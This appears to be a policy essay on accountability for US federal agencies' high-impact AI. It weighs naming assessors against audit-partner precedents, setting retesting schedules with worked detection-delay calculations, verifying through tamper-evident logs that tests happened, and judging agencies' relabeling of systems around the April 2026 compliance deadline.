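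If assessors were named, someone angry about face recognition could find a reviewer's home address and harass her. A vendor or politician could also pressure her, whereas now only her colleagues know whom to pressure. She might leave out criticism she would have made anonymously. Financial regulators heard similar objections when they proposed naming auditors, and researchers have since studied what happened.

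### The American rule on audit partners

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In 2009 it suggested that the engagement partner, the member of an audit firm who leads an audit, should personally sign the audit report. Investors liked the idea, but the large audit firms didn't, and the board adopted a compromise six years later, after receiving 184 comment letters. For reports issued since January 31, 2017, the firm must file the partner's name on a separate form, in most cases within 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The partner doesn't have to sign the report, partly because firms feared that naming partners in it would expose them to more lawsuits.

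The board gave its reasons in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016). It expected the names to become more useful to investors as partners built up track records, and it thought partners would take more care if their reputations were public. It also wanted firms to be publicly accountable for the partners they assigned. Its inspectors had found firms that failed to rotate partners as the law requires, and it had penalized firms for putting unqualified partners in charge.

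Some commenters asked for a safety exception like the one in European Union law, for cases where naming the auditor could put somebody in serious and immediate danger. The board refused because American companies already had to name their financial executives and directors, and it saw no sign that this had put them in more danger. Other commenters predicted that named partners would avoid the most challenging audits. The board replied that public reputations could be useful to investors, which is probably true but doesn't answer the point about difficult audits. A federal employee with a choice might likewise prefer reviewing a document summarizer to reviewing face recognition software.

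The board did not require firms to name the "engagement quality reviewer," who checks the audit team's work. It considered that role important but not comparable with the partner's. The quality reviewer is the closest match to the reviewer in M-25-21, so the rule is a much better precedent for naming whoever leads a test than for naming a colleague who comments on an impact assessment.

By contrast, China's two main stock exchanges have since March 2020 required companies to publish the names, years of practice and main projects of the two auditors who will sign the report and of the quality reviewer, according to *The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure*. Companies must do this before shareholders vote on the appointment.

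### What changed after the names came out

*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that in the first year of the American rule, audit quality and fees both rose significantly and auditors finished sooner. But a comparison of one year with the next can't separate the effect of naming partners from the effects of other changes.

*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) tried to separate them. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so the study used nine indirect measures. One was discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' judgment and is easiest for them to manipulate. The study compared companies whose auditors had to disclose partners' names for the first time with two other groups. In one, the public could already identify the partner from records of the annual shareholder meeting.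 In the other, the auditors had signed shortly before the rule took effect. If disclosing names improved audits, audit quality should have risen more at the newly affected companies than in either of the other groups.

Cunningham and colleagues found no significant difference on eight of the nine measures. On the ninth, the newly affected companies became quicker to recognize bad news in their earnings, relative to good news. Their audit fees rose about 4 percent more than those of companies whose audit partners were already identifiable, but not significantly more than those of the companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule. A third comparison, with British companies, showed no significant effect on quality or fees.

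A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so the researchers used confidence intervals to see how large an effect they might have missed. For discretionary accruals, one interval ran from −0.019 to 0.014, where a negative number means less room for manipulation. Carcello and Li had earlier estimated the effect of a British rule at −0.041, well outside that range. The American rule therefore probably did less than the British one, at least at first.

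British partners have to sign the audit report, which may make them feel more responsible than being named on a form filed weeks later. Britain also doesn't allow class action lawsuits, so its partners may have had less to fear before the rule. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that British analysts had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved. But Blay and colleagues detected no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced a signature rule, so even similar rules don't reliably produce better work.

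Investors did not seem interested in the American names at first either. Doxey, Lawson and colleagues (2021), in *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, looked at trading volume, share price movements and the gap between buying and selling prices over the first three years. They found little sign that investors responded when firms disclosed the names. Even the names of partners with a record of restatements (corrections to published accounts) produced no significant response.

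Later work found an effect by looking at restatements. In *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson report that when one of a partner's clients announced a restatement, shares in the partner's other clients did worse than those of other companies that the restatement affected, by 0.86 percentage points on average. The fall was larger for more severe restatements. In an experiment with 157 people experienced in finance and share trading, naming the partner made them think worse of the partner's other clients after a restatement, CPA Practice Advisor reported.

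These results show that investors use the names, but not whether they use them well, since the other clients' accounts may have been sound. Aobdia also advises the PCAOB, which wrote the rule. The blog discloses this, so readers can weigh the finding with that in mind. They could not look into such a connection themselves if the study were anonymous.

The Chinese evidence suggests that readers respond more to a name when useful facts come with it. Share prices rose when companies announced auditors under the new rules, but not when they made similar announcements under the old ones. Investors responded most to facts in the announcement, such as an auditor's years of practice. They responded weakly to facts they had to look up, such as whether the auditor's past clients had restated their accounts, and not at all to facts that took complicated analysis to work out. China changed its securities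 law at about the same time, so the cause is less certain, but that change would not obviously make investors care more about the facts that were easiest to find.

### How far this applies to civil servants

The audit studies are a reason not to expect quick results from publishing reviewers' names. Investors visibly reacted only after names had been published for years and a public failure had followed. When a company restates its accounts, investors have a clear signal that an earlier audit may have missed something, but federal agencies have no standard way to announce that an AI impact assessment was wrong. Investors can also sell their shares, while a tenant who distrusts the rent agency's reviewer can't move her claim to another agency.

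Names could matter more in government than in American auditing. Audit partners already faced lawsuits, inspections and penalties, so a form naming them may have added little. Most federal AI reviewers face nothing similar. A reviewer has little to lose by skimming an assessment if no one outside her office will ever learn who approved it. Publishing her name would change that, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

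Naming could also change what reviewers write. Cunningham and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which named partners collect more evidence and report more cautiously than is best for anyone. It's hard to say what caution would mean for a federal reviewer. She might object to a harmless system because she fears being named in a news story about it, or drop a sound objection because she fears a call from the vendor's congressman. The first mistake wastes the agency's time, and the second could leave a family without rent support.

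### Federal reviewers who are already named

Federal agencies have some experience with naming reviewers. In January 2005 OMB (2005) issued a bulletin on peer review, which is expert criticism of scientific work before an agency publishes it. For the most important assessments, OMB told agencies to publish the reviewers' names, the instructions they received, their reports and the agency's response. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reports that the requirement to name reviewers was among the last changes to the bulletin.

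An earlier draft had gone further and linked each reviewer to her comments. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that this would weaken "frank assessments on the quality of science," and OMB dropped the idea. As COGR explained to its members, the final version let the public learn who sat on a panel and what it concluded, but agencies did not have to attribute particular criticisms to individual reviewers.

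That compromise would not work for an AI impact assessment with a single reviewer. If the agency published her name and her comments, readers would know she wrote them. An agency could appoint three reviewers and publish a joint report, but small agencies may struggle to find even one. The bulletin also covered science that agencies release to the public, but most agencies do not publish their AI impact assessments.

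When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it can publish an *Officer/Employee List* of the employees who took part in the decision and agreed to be identified. The list for one application has 22 names, but readers can't tell how many others took part and declined. The list for Korlym, a brand of mifepristone approved for a hormonal disorder, has no names because nobody consented. FDA doesn't give a reason, but doctors also use mifepristone for abortions, and it would be understandable if the staff feared harassment.

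Asking for consent protects people who have good reason to worry. It also means the public is least likely to get names for the most disputed decisions, which it most wants to examine. If agencies applied the same rule to AI, they would probably name the reviewers of chatbots but not those of software that helps decide whom to detain.

### Four kinds of disclosure

An agency does not have to choose between publishing a name and publishing nothing. It can name the person, name only her organization, publish her role and conflicts of interest, or give the details only to Congress and the inspector general. The best choice depends on who the assessor is:

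| | In-house reviewer of a police face search | Contractor with other sales to the agency | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name the person** | Risks harassment, and few readers will know her work | Adds little to the name of the firm | Lets experts look up her publications |
| **Name the organization** | Adds nothing, since she must work for the agency | Lets outsiders look up its federal contracts | Shows whether its parent department runs the system |
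| **Publish role and conflicts** | Shows her expertise and whom she reports to | Shows how large the conflict is, if the firm lists all its sales | Shows who paid and whether the laboratory helped build the system |
| **Tell only Congress and the inspector general** | Lets them check her independence, if they have time | Keeps rivals and reporters from spotting an undisclosed sale | Makes sense for classified work |

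The police reviewer is a federal employee who reads the impact assessment for software that searches for suspects' faces. The PCAOB's answer on safety doesn't apply to her, because it relied on executives and directors already being public figures. She is not one, and some of the people the software finds may be dangerous. The agency should publish her qualifications, the office she works in, the rank of the person who appraises her and any conflicts of interest. It should give her name only to the inspector general, so that somebody independent can check the description.

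The agency could also identify assessors by number, an idea from the audit form. Audit firms must give each engagement partner a ten-digit number, and can't reassign it after the partner leaves. The PCAOB wanted the numbers to prevent confusion between partners with similar names, but the agency could use them without names. If it published "reviewer 00417" beside each of one reviewer's assessments, outsiders could see, for example, that she had approved eleven systems and that two later failed. If she were the only statistician in her office, colleagues and reporters would soon guess who she was, so the number would protect her much better in a large department.

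Unlike the assessors, the official who accepts the risk has the authority to launch the system. She usually runs the program, and in many agencies the public can already find her name on an organization chart, so publishing that she signed would expose her to little extra danger. It would also put responsibility for the decision on her instead of on the colleague who advised her. If an agency publishes only one name, it should be hers. An exception like the European one would be reasonable for an official who faces a specific threat.

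A contractor has much less claim to privacy. Suppose the police agency pays a firm $150,000 to test the face search and $6 million a year for an unrelated chatbot. If the agency disclosed only that the tester has other business with it, readers wouldn't learn that the other business is worth 40 times as much. The agency should publish the firm's name and both amounts. Journalists could then compare them with public contract records, and a competitor could point out a sale that the firm left out. There is precedent for naming the firm, since FedRAMP already publishes the names of its recognized assessors. The analyst who did the work can stay anonymous unless she wants the credit.

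For the contractor, telling only Congress and the inspector general would be a poor substitute for public disclosure. They would have to know the firm's whole business to notice a sale left out of its disclosure, and the people most likely to notice the omission would never see the disclosure.

When a national laboratory carries out an assessment, readers mostly need to know which laboratory it was. If they know that the Energy Department owns the laboratory, they can ask whether it should be testing that department's software. Individual scientists often want to sign their research, and the agency should let them but needn't require it. For classified systems, the agency may be legally allowed to disclose the assessors' identities only to overseers with security clearances.

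The greater danger with a laboratory is that the agency will use the laboratory's reputation to make a weak test look rigorous. If the agency supplied only clear mugshots and asked for one overall error rate, it could truthfully say the system was "tested by a national laboratory", but the public would learn very little about searches that start from blurry street photographs. The laboratory should be free to publish its own short statement explaining which photographs it used, who chose them, and what the agency did not ask it to test.

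## How often systems are tested again, and who decides

Even a careful test by a national laboratory describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Afterward, the agency may change the cutoff, the vendor may replace the model, or different people may start to apply. How often an agency tests a system again, and after what events, affects how long such a change can go unnoticed.

An agency can set the cadence in three ways, and can combine them:

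- **By the calendar.** The agency repeats the test on fixed dates, such as every January.
- **By event.** The agency tests again after a significant modification, a serious incident or the arrival of a new group of users.
- **By continuous sampling.** Staff check a random sample of real cases every month and watch the error rate.

A yearly test is hard to postpone without anyone noticing, but a fault that appears the day after the test can do harm for a year. Testing triggered by an event is faster if somebody notices the event and admits that it matters. Continuous sampling can catch changes that nobody noticed, but it takes up staff time every month, and small changes may still take years to show.

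### What the federal rules require

M-25-21 sets no interval for retesting. Vought tells agencies to update their impact assessments "periodically and throughout the AI's lifecycle, as appropriate," and lets them set the schedule in each assessment. Agencies must also conduct "testing and periodic human review" of high-impact systems in use, but only "where feasible." Nothing in the memorandum plainly rules out an agency scheduling updates every five years.

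The office that wants the system usually proposes the schedule. The independent reviewer can object to it, and the official who accepts the risk signs the assessment. The Chief AI Officer must set up processes for monitoring high-impact uses, and could use them to set how often systems across the agency must be tested at a minimum. OMB can ask for the records but does not approve the schedule. At the rent agency, the head of the fraud office could therefore decide how often to test her own software, and the tests would take her own staff's time.

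The Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, was stricter. It required human review "at least on an annual basis," and again whenever the system or its setting changed significantly. The review had to include "renewed testing for performance of the AI in a real-world context." M-24-10 also recommended, but did not require, that agencies introduce new or updated features gradually where possible, to leave time to spot problems. Vought kept the memorandum's ongoing monitoring and testing prompted by events, but dropped the yearly minimum. The yearly rule had applied for only about four months, and many systems had extensions, so there is no useful record of whether agencies would have complied.

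Vought does set deadlines for paperwork, such as a yearly inventory, a yearly certification of waivers and a compliance plan every two years until 2036. Agencies must therefore reconsider every year any decision to excuse a system from monitoring, but they can choose how often to monitor the rest.

### What counts as a significant modification

Vought defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that "meaningfully alters" its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The rent agency might apply the definition like this:

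| Change | Significant modification? |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No |
| Officers start suspending payments on the score alone | Yes, because the purpose has changed |
| The agency extends the software to a region full of seasonal workers | Almost certainly, because the test covered only 50 such households |
| The vendor installs a new model that is more accurate on average | Probably, because the old error rates describe a different model |
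| A recession changes who applies for rent support | Unclear, because nobody updated anything |

The definition is broad but hard to use to decide when to retest. An agency may not know whether a new model has changed the software's impact until it tests the model, so an official who assumes the change is harmless won't find out if that assumption is wrong. Security officials use a more practical definition, which they can apply before seeing any test results. As FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* explains, NIST calls a change significant if it is "likely to substantively affect" a system's security or privacy.

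Vought's monitoring rule covers changes in "the context of use or associated data," so the agency should still be watching for the recession's effects, but no particular event would prompt a new test.

### How errors rise while the code stays the same

Suppose the rent agency also buys software that helps decide 10,000 applications a month. Officers make the final decisions after seeing the software's recommendations, and 5 percent of those decisions are wrong.

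A change in the applicants could raise that rate. Suppose the agency gets 4 percent of decisions wrong for people with steady wages and 14 percent wrong for people with irregular income. If a tenth of applicants have irregular income, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5 percent. If layoffs push that share to 40 percent, the rate rises to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 14 = 8 percent. The agency then makes 800 mistakes a month instead of 500, even though its error rate for each group hasn't changed.

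Staff habits could have the same effect. For example, if the software's recommendation is wrong in 10 percent of cases and officers catch half of those mistakes, 5 percent of cases are decided wrongly. After a year of mostly good recommendations, officers may read the files less carefully and catch only a fifth of the mistakes, which raises the figure to 8 percent. A new test of the software alone would miss this increase, because the software's own error rate would still be 10 percent.

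A change in the data can also cause errors. If a state starts sending wage records weekly instead of monthly, and the software still treats each record as a month's pay, many tenants will look poorer than they are.

### The update nobody announces

A vendor's unannounced model update is the hardest of these triggers to catch. The agency knows when it has changed its own income rules, and its caseload figures may show a recession. But when a vendor replaces the model behind an online service, the product's name, price and screen can all stay the same. The vendor may also consider the new model an improvement because it makes fewer mistakes on average, even if it makes more mistakes about seasonal workers.

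The agency's best protection is the contract. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the memorandum on buying AI known as M-25-22, covers several useful terms but makes only some of them compulsory:

| Contract term | Status | Help with a silent update |
|---|---|---|
| The agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system, for example on a "quarterly or biannual" basis | Required | Could reveal the update, if the agency uses the right |
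| The vendor gives the agency the access and time it needs for independent evaluation, or runs the tests itself under close monitoring | Required | Lets the agency compare results before and after |
| The vendor meets performance standards before releasing a new version, or restores the old version if the new one falls short | Encouraged | Limits the damage |
| The vendor gives notice before adding new AI features or components | Agencies "should consider" it | Reveals the update in advance, if a replacement model counts as a new component |

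The two required terms let the agency find changes, but a term requiring the vendor to report them is optional. M-25-22 applies only to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them. It excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, so an agency might get none of these protections for an assistant built into its office software.

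A better contract would require the vendor to record the exact model version with every output, give 30 days' notice of a change, and keep the old version running during that time. The agency could then run both versions on the same applications and review the cases where their outputs differ. For an urgent security fix, the vendor could give notice the same day.

The agency can also check for changes itself by running the same 200 old applications through the software every week. If the software normally gives the same answer to the same application, even one different answer suggests that something has changed. Chatbots often vary their answers anyway, so for them the agency would have to look for a shift in the error rate. In M-25-22, OMB says vendors should not have access to the data used in independent evaluations, which is hard to arrange when the agency sends the same cases to a vendor's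 server every week, so the agency should replace some of the cases regularly. It also needs to test a sample of new applications, because repeating old ones can't show whether the applicants have changed.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose the agency's error rate has risen from 5 to 8 percent, for whatever reason. Each month, experienced officers decide 100 randomly chosen applications again without seeing the first decision. The number of reviews they need, *n*, is approximately:

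*n* = [(*z*α√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*β√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the old error rate, 0.05, and *p*₁ is the new one, 0.08. The agency accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, which makes *z*α 1.645 in a one-sided test (one that looks only for a rise). It wants an 80 percent chance of catching the rise, known as 80 percent power, which makes *z*β 0.842. The calculation is then:

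*n* = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.271) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

With 383 reviews, the agency would expect about 19 errors at the old error rate and 31 at the new one, and it would investigate if it found 27 or more. At 100 reviews a month, completing the reviews takes about four months. The higher rate causes 300 extra errors a month, so the agency would make about 1,200 extra errors before it noticed.

If the agency tested only once a year, a rise that began just after a test would cause up to 3,600 extra errors before the next one. If the rise were equally likely to begin at any time of year, it would cause about 1,800 on average. A yearly test would also need about 383 reviews to have the same chance of catching the rise.

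The size of the rise makes a large difference:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Reviews needed | Time at 100 a month | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,118 | 32 months | 3,200 |
| 8% | 383 | 4 months | 1,200 |
| 10% | 150 | 2 months | 1,000 |

A small rise in the error rate can therefore do more total harm than a large one, because it takes much longer to notice. More reviews shorten the delay. With 200 reviews a month, the agency would need about two months to catch the rise to 8 percent and would make about 600 extra errors.

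These figures are somewhat optimistic. The agency has a one-in-five chance of missing the rise in the first 383 reviews, and if the rise begins partway through, the earlier cases will make it harder to detect. Testing every four months also creates about a 14 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. A rise within a small group is even harder to detect. If seasonal workers submit a tenth of the applications, only about 10 of the 100 monthly reviews will concern them, and the agency would need more than three years to catch the same rise in their error rate. It should review a larger share of their cases and adjust for this in the overall rate.

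### The timetable for computer security

Federal computer security has had fixed timetables for much longer. OMB used to require agencies to reauthorize each computer system at least every three years. It has since pushed them toward ongoing authorization, in which officials use a steady flow of security information to decide whether a system may keep running.

FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services, sorts them into four classes, from A, a transitional class, to D, which replaced the old "High" level, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires companies in Classes B, C and D to complete an independent assessment at least once a year, but makes it optional for Class A. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) also requires companies to supply a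 report every three months.

The program is changing how it handles events. Companies used to need approval for significant changes to a service. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that they would no longer have to "ask the government for permission to improve their own service" and could send notifications instead. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts the changes into three types:

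| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal customers' data | 30 and 10 business days before the change, and again afterward |

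The company decides which type applies, but it must evaluate every potentially significant change and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. Companies that already hold a certification must follow these rules from January 1, 2027, with a grace period.

Notice of an adaptive change would often come too late for an agency concerned about accuracy. If a service automatically moves its customers to a newly added model, the rent agency could decide nearly 5,000 applications before the notice was due. An agency that keeps using the old model is not affected. FedRAMP designed these categories around security, and a model that wrongly rejects more tenants may be just as secure as the old one.

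According to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, FedRAMP's leaders designed the program's new path to certification, FedRAMP 20x, to move away from "point-in-time assessments" and toward persistent assurance. The new path still keeps the yearly assessment. Automated checks suit security because a computer can confirm every hour that a firewall is blocking traffic. An agency that copied this approach for AI would still need people to review cases, because no automated check can confirm that a tenant was really eligible.

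### Planned changes to medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the AI that doctors use, such as software that detects growths during a colonoscopy. Its rules for changes generally depend on events rather than a fixed schedule. A manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, even if there is no proof that the change has had an effect.

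This rule was awkward for software that developers expect to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress let FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan," in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and the risks of each. If FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

The maker of a colonoscopy tool might plan to retrain it on images from new cameras. The plan might require each new version to find at least 92 percent of growths in a set of images the developers have not used for training, with no more false alarms than before. A version that found only 91 percent could not be released under the plan.

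The rent agency could put a similar plan in its contract, with limits on both kinds of error for seasonal workers as well as for tenants overall. The vendor could then make frequent improvements without long negotiations, and the agency would have set the pass mark before seeing the results. But such a plan covers only changes the manufacturer expects to make, so a veterans' hospital would still need to monitor how its doctors use the tool, in case they begin to rely on it too much.

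### The schedules agencies publish

The use case inventory has no field for the testing interval, so a tenant has no obvious place to find out when the rent agency will next test its software. A cloud company, by contrast, can look up the exact dates of its federal deadlines.

Several dates in agencies' public documents are for things other than retesting, such as the Labor Department's deadline for fixing noncompliant systems and the Defense Department's yearly review of its AI strategy. The inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app used by immigration agents, confirms that monitoring protocols exist but gives no frequency for the monitoring.

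OMB could fix this by adding a field to the inventory for the date of each system's next test. Each agency should already have a schedule in its impact assessment, so it would only have to copy the date.

### A fixed minimum or a schedule scaled to risk

There is a good case for letting agencies choose their own intervals. Vought wants risk management to be "proportionate to the anticipated risk," and high-impact systems differ greatly. Software that decides 10,000 applications a month can do a lot of harm between yearly tests, while a tool that removes personal information from a few documents may not need a full test every year. Tests also take staff time. If each review takes an hour, 383 reviews take one employee almost ten weeks, and a small agency may have only one employee who can do them. And if the rule sets a yearly minimum, an agency that should test every month may test only once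 a year.

An agency that wants to match its testing schedule to risk can start by deciding how much harm it will tolerate. If it makes *D* decisions a month and the error rate rises by *r*, it makes *Dr* extra errors a month. To keep the total below a limit *L*, it must notice the rise within *L* / (*Dr*) months. Suppose the official who accepts the risk at the rent agency sets a limit of 600 extra errors from a three-point rise. The agency then has 600 / (10,000 × 0.03) = 2 months to notice the rise, which requires about 192 reviews a month. A lower limit would make sense for errors that could cause families to lose their homes.

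The same calculation shows why a fixed minimum is useful. For a tool that makes 500 decisions a month, the formula allows 40 months between tests. But that assumes the error rate rises by three points, and nobody knows in advance how bad a faulty update will be. An update that raised the error rate from 5 to 40 percent would cause 175 extra errors a month, or 7,000 in 40 months. People might complain long before then, but an agency shouldn't rely on complaints from applicants who may not know that software was involved.

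Incentives are another reason to set a minimum frequency for tests. The office that chooses the schedule often has to find the staff for the tests, and a bad result could embarrass it or force it to switch off a system it likes. A busy manager can easily find reasons to delay. Under a yearly limit, such as the one New York City sets for bias audits of some hiring software, she would need someone else to accept her reason for delaying.

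FedRAMP sets a minimum frequency for assessments but still adjusts for risk. It requires yearly assessments in the three higher classes, and it can require a company under a formal corrective action plan to get approval before making changes. It is an imperfect model for agency AI because cloud companies normally pay their assessors, whereas an agency would have to test its AI with its own staff or budget.

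The best rule would be to test deployed high-impact systems at least once a year and again after any change that could affect the results, with monthly sampling where the agency makes enough decisions to justify it. OMB could reuse the yearly minimum it wrote in 2024. An agency with a good reason to test less often could ask its Chief AI Officer for a waiver, but would have to publish the justification.

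## How anyone can verify that the checks took place

A yearly testing rule is useful only if somebody can find out whether agencies followed it. Suppose the rent agency says, "We test our software every January." It is claiming that staff ran a test, that they ran it on schedule, and that they tested the version officers now use. If staff test version 3.1 in January and the vendor installs version 3.2 in March, an official could truthfully say in April that the agency had tested its software on time, even though nobody had tested the version then being used to choose households.

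### What would prove each claim

| Claim | Record that would establish it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran a test | A dated report with the method, the cases and the results | Agency staff, OMB, the inspector general and GAO |
| They ran it on schedule | A schedule fixed in advance, with the date on which staff finished each test | The same people, and the public if the agency posts the dates |
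| They tested the version now in use | A version identifier in the report that matches the one in the live system's records | Anyone with access to the live system, such as agency engineers, the vendor or an auditor |

A "yes" in the public inventory addresses only the first claim, and readers have to take the agency's word for it.

A date at the top of a report is weak evidence too, because somebody could write the report the night before an inspector arrives. A tamper-evident log would make that much harder. A computer can turn any file into a short code called a hash, which changes if even one character of the file changes. The rent agency could publish the hash of its test report in January without revealing the contents. An inspector who got the report in June could compute the hash again and compare it with the published one to see whether anyone had altered the file.

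For a series of tests, each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it: *h*ₖ = H(*e*ₖ, *h*ₖ₋₁), where *e*ₖ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If someone later changed the entry for 2026, every hash after it would change, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash could detect the change.

Even a perfect log can't show that a test was good. An agency could also run three tests and record only the one that went well. Requiring staff to log the plan and pass mark before each test would make the other two harder to hide, because a plan without a result would stand out. M-25-21 doesn't require such a log. Vought tells agencies to develop "processes enabling traceability and transparency" in their monitoring, but only "where possible."

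An agency that runs a model on its own server can easily verify that it is the tested version by hashing the model file and comparing the result with the hash in the test report. For an online service, the agency has to trust the vendor's version label.

### The means that already exist

OMB is in the best position to compare agencies' records. Agencies must be prepared to report on the minimum practices to OMB in "periodic accountability reviews," in the yearly inventory or on request. OMB could ask the rent agency for its test report, the date and the version number. But the memorandum doesn't set a schedule for the reviews or require OMB to publish its findings.

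The public can read agencies' compliance plans, but these mostly describe what agencies intend to do. The plans were due by September 30, 2025, and FedScoop found about 20 of them that autumn. Nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had published neither a plan nor an AI strategy, though a government shutdown was under way and the Justice and Defense departments said they would post theirs later. The next plans aren't due until 2027.

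The inventory is more up to date, but it is hard to follow a system in it from one year to the next. OMB gives each use case an identifier that agencies must not reuse, but lets agencies remove the identifiers from the public version. FedScoop reported that some agencies don't maintain them. If the rent agency's "Household Scoring Tool" disappeared one year and an "Eligibility Insights Platform" appeared the next, outsiders could not be sure whether the second was a new system or the first renamed. Agencies must list a retired use for one year and can then drop it.

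The strongest rule requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. But each agency applies this rule to itself, and M-25-21 doesn't require it to announce that it has stopped using a system or explain why.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document that they had applied the minimum practices to their high-impact AI. OMB had also told them to update their inventories "as appropriate" to reflect the deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and looked at what they had posted:

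| Agency | Detail added | Uses that left the high-impact rules |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Risk levels and safeguards | Paused or discontinued any that fell short, without saying how many |
| Veterans Affairs | Answers to all nine risk questions | Four went from deployed to pre-deployment or retired |
| NASA | Progress on its one high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished | Removed any that fell short, without saying how many |
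| State | Some safeguards for two uses, but nothing on appeals | One pilot retired |
| Environmental Protection Agency | An updated inventory | A records management system lost the high-impact label |
| Energy | An updated inventory | Both deployed high-impact uses lost the label |

Five departments neither replied nor posted an update: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS).

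No agency reported granting a waiver in the compliance plans that FedScoop found in 2025. The only waiver FedScoop described in April was a puzzling one from the Department of Energy for a document search tool at Los Alamos. Agencies either found little need for waivers or preferred other ways of dealing with the deadline.

In the update DHS posted in July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a high-impact tool that captures and analyzes license plates back to the pilot stage, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the entry's safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress," according to FedScoop. A dated certificate from the Chief AI Officer and a planned end date would help show whether the tool qualifies for the pilot exemption.

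Several high-impact systems did go out of use. DHS's update listed four retirements since January, including a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water and ICE's "Hurricane Score." ICE had used the score since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely immigrants were to evade detection while their cases were pending. ICE also retired résumé-screening software it had introduced only that January.

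FedScoop reported no case in which an agency said it had switched off a specific, named system for failing the minimum practices. Labor came closest, saying it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet federal standards. NASA's statement is ambiguous, because "removed" could refer to the software or to its entry in the inventory. The State Department's spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, even though its own inventory showed a newly retired pilot. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended.

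The deadline therefore appears to have led agencies to publish more about some systems, and a few systems left service around the same time. It is much less clear whether the deadline made anyone safer. DHS had deployed high-impact tools in April without publishing finished safeguards for them, and outsiders still can't tell whether it had the safeguards, turned the tools off or kept using them without safeguards.

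### Why a relabeling is hard to judge

The two uses that Energy relabeled were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general-purpose Microsoft tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Readers can't tell from the product's name whether removing the high-impact label was justified, because that depends on how the laboratory uses it. If scientists there use Copilot to summarize meetings, the laboratory was probably wrong to apply the label in the first place, but if managers use it to rank job applicants, removing the label was probably a mistake or an evasion.

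An agency that wants to avoid the rules has a good reason to relabel a system just before a deadline, but so does a conscientious agency that has finally reviewed its list, so the timing doesn't show whether the relabeling is justified. If an outsider thinks half of all relabelings are justified, seeing the new label should leave her estimate at 50 percent, because honest and evasive agencies publish the same label.

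A written reason would help if evasive agencies found it harder to supply one. Suppose 90 percent of justified relabelings come with a specific, checkable reason, but only 30 percent of evasive ones do. If the outsider starts by assuming a 50 percent chance that a relabeling is justified, she should raise her estimate to 75 percent when she sees such a reason and lower it to about 13 percent when she doesn't. But if nobody checks the reasons, evasive agencies can write them as easily as honest ones, and her estimate should stay at 50 percent.

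DHS did publish a reason for one of its downgrades. It said the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications, is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called a written justification "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet." DHS's reason is plausible, but the tool also uses face recognition to detect fraud. An auditor would have to see how often officers act on a face match without other evidence to check the reason.

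Agencies also sometimes move a system into a stricter category. In the same update, DHS reclassified the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine" as high-impact and filled in its safeguards. Bowman took this as a sign that reclassification can work.

### New York City's audit law

Researchers have studied the same problem in New York City, where Local Law 144 has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day.

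The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two companies could therefore use the same software but have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The federal argument over what counts as a principal basis is very similar.

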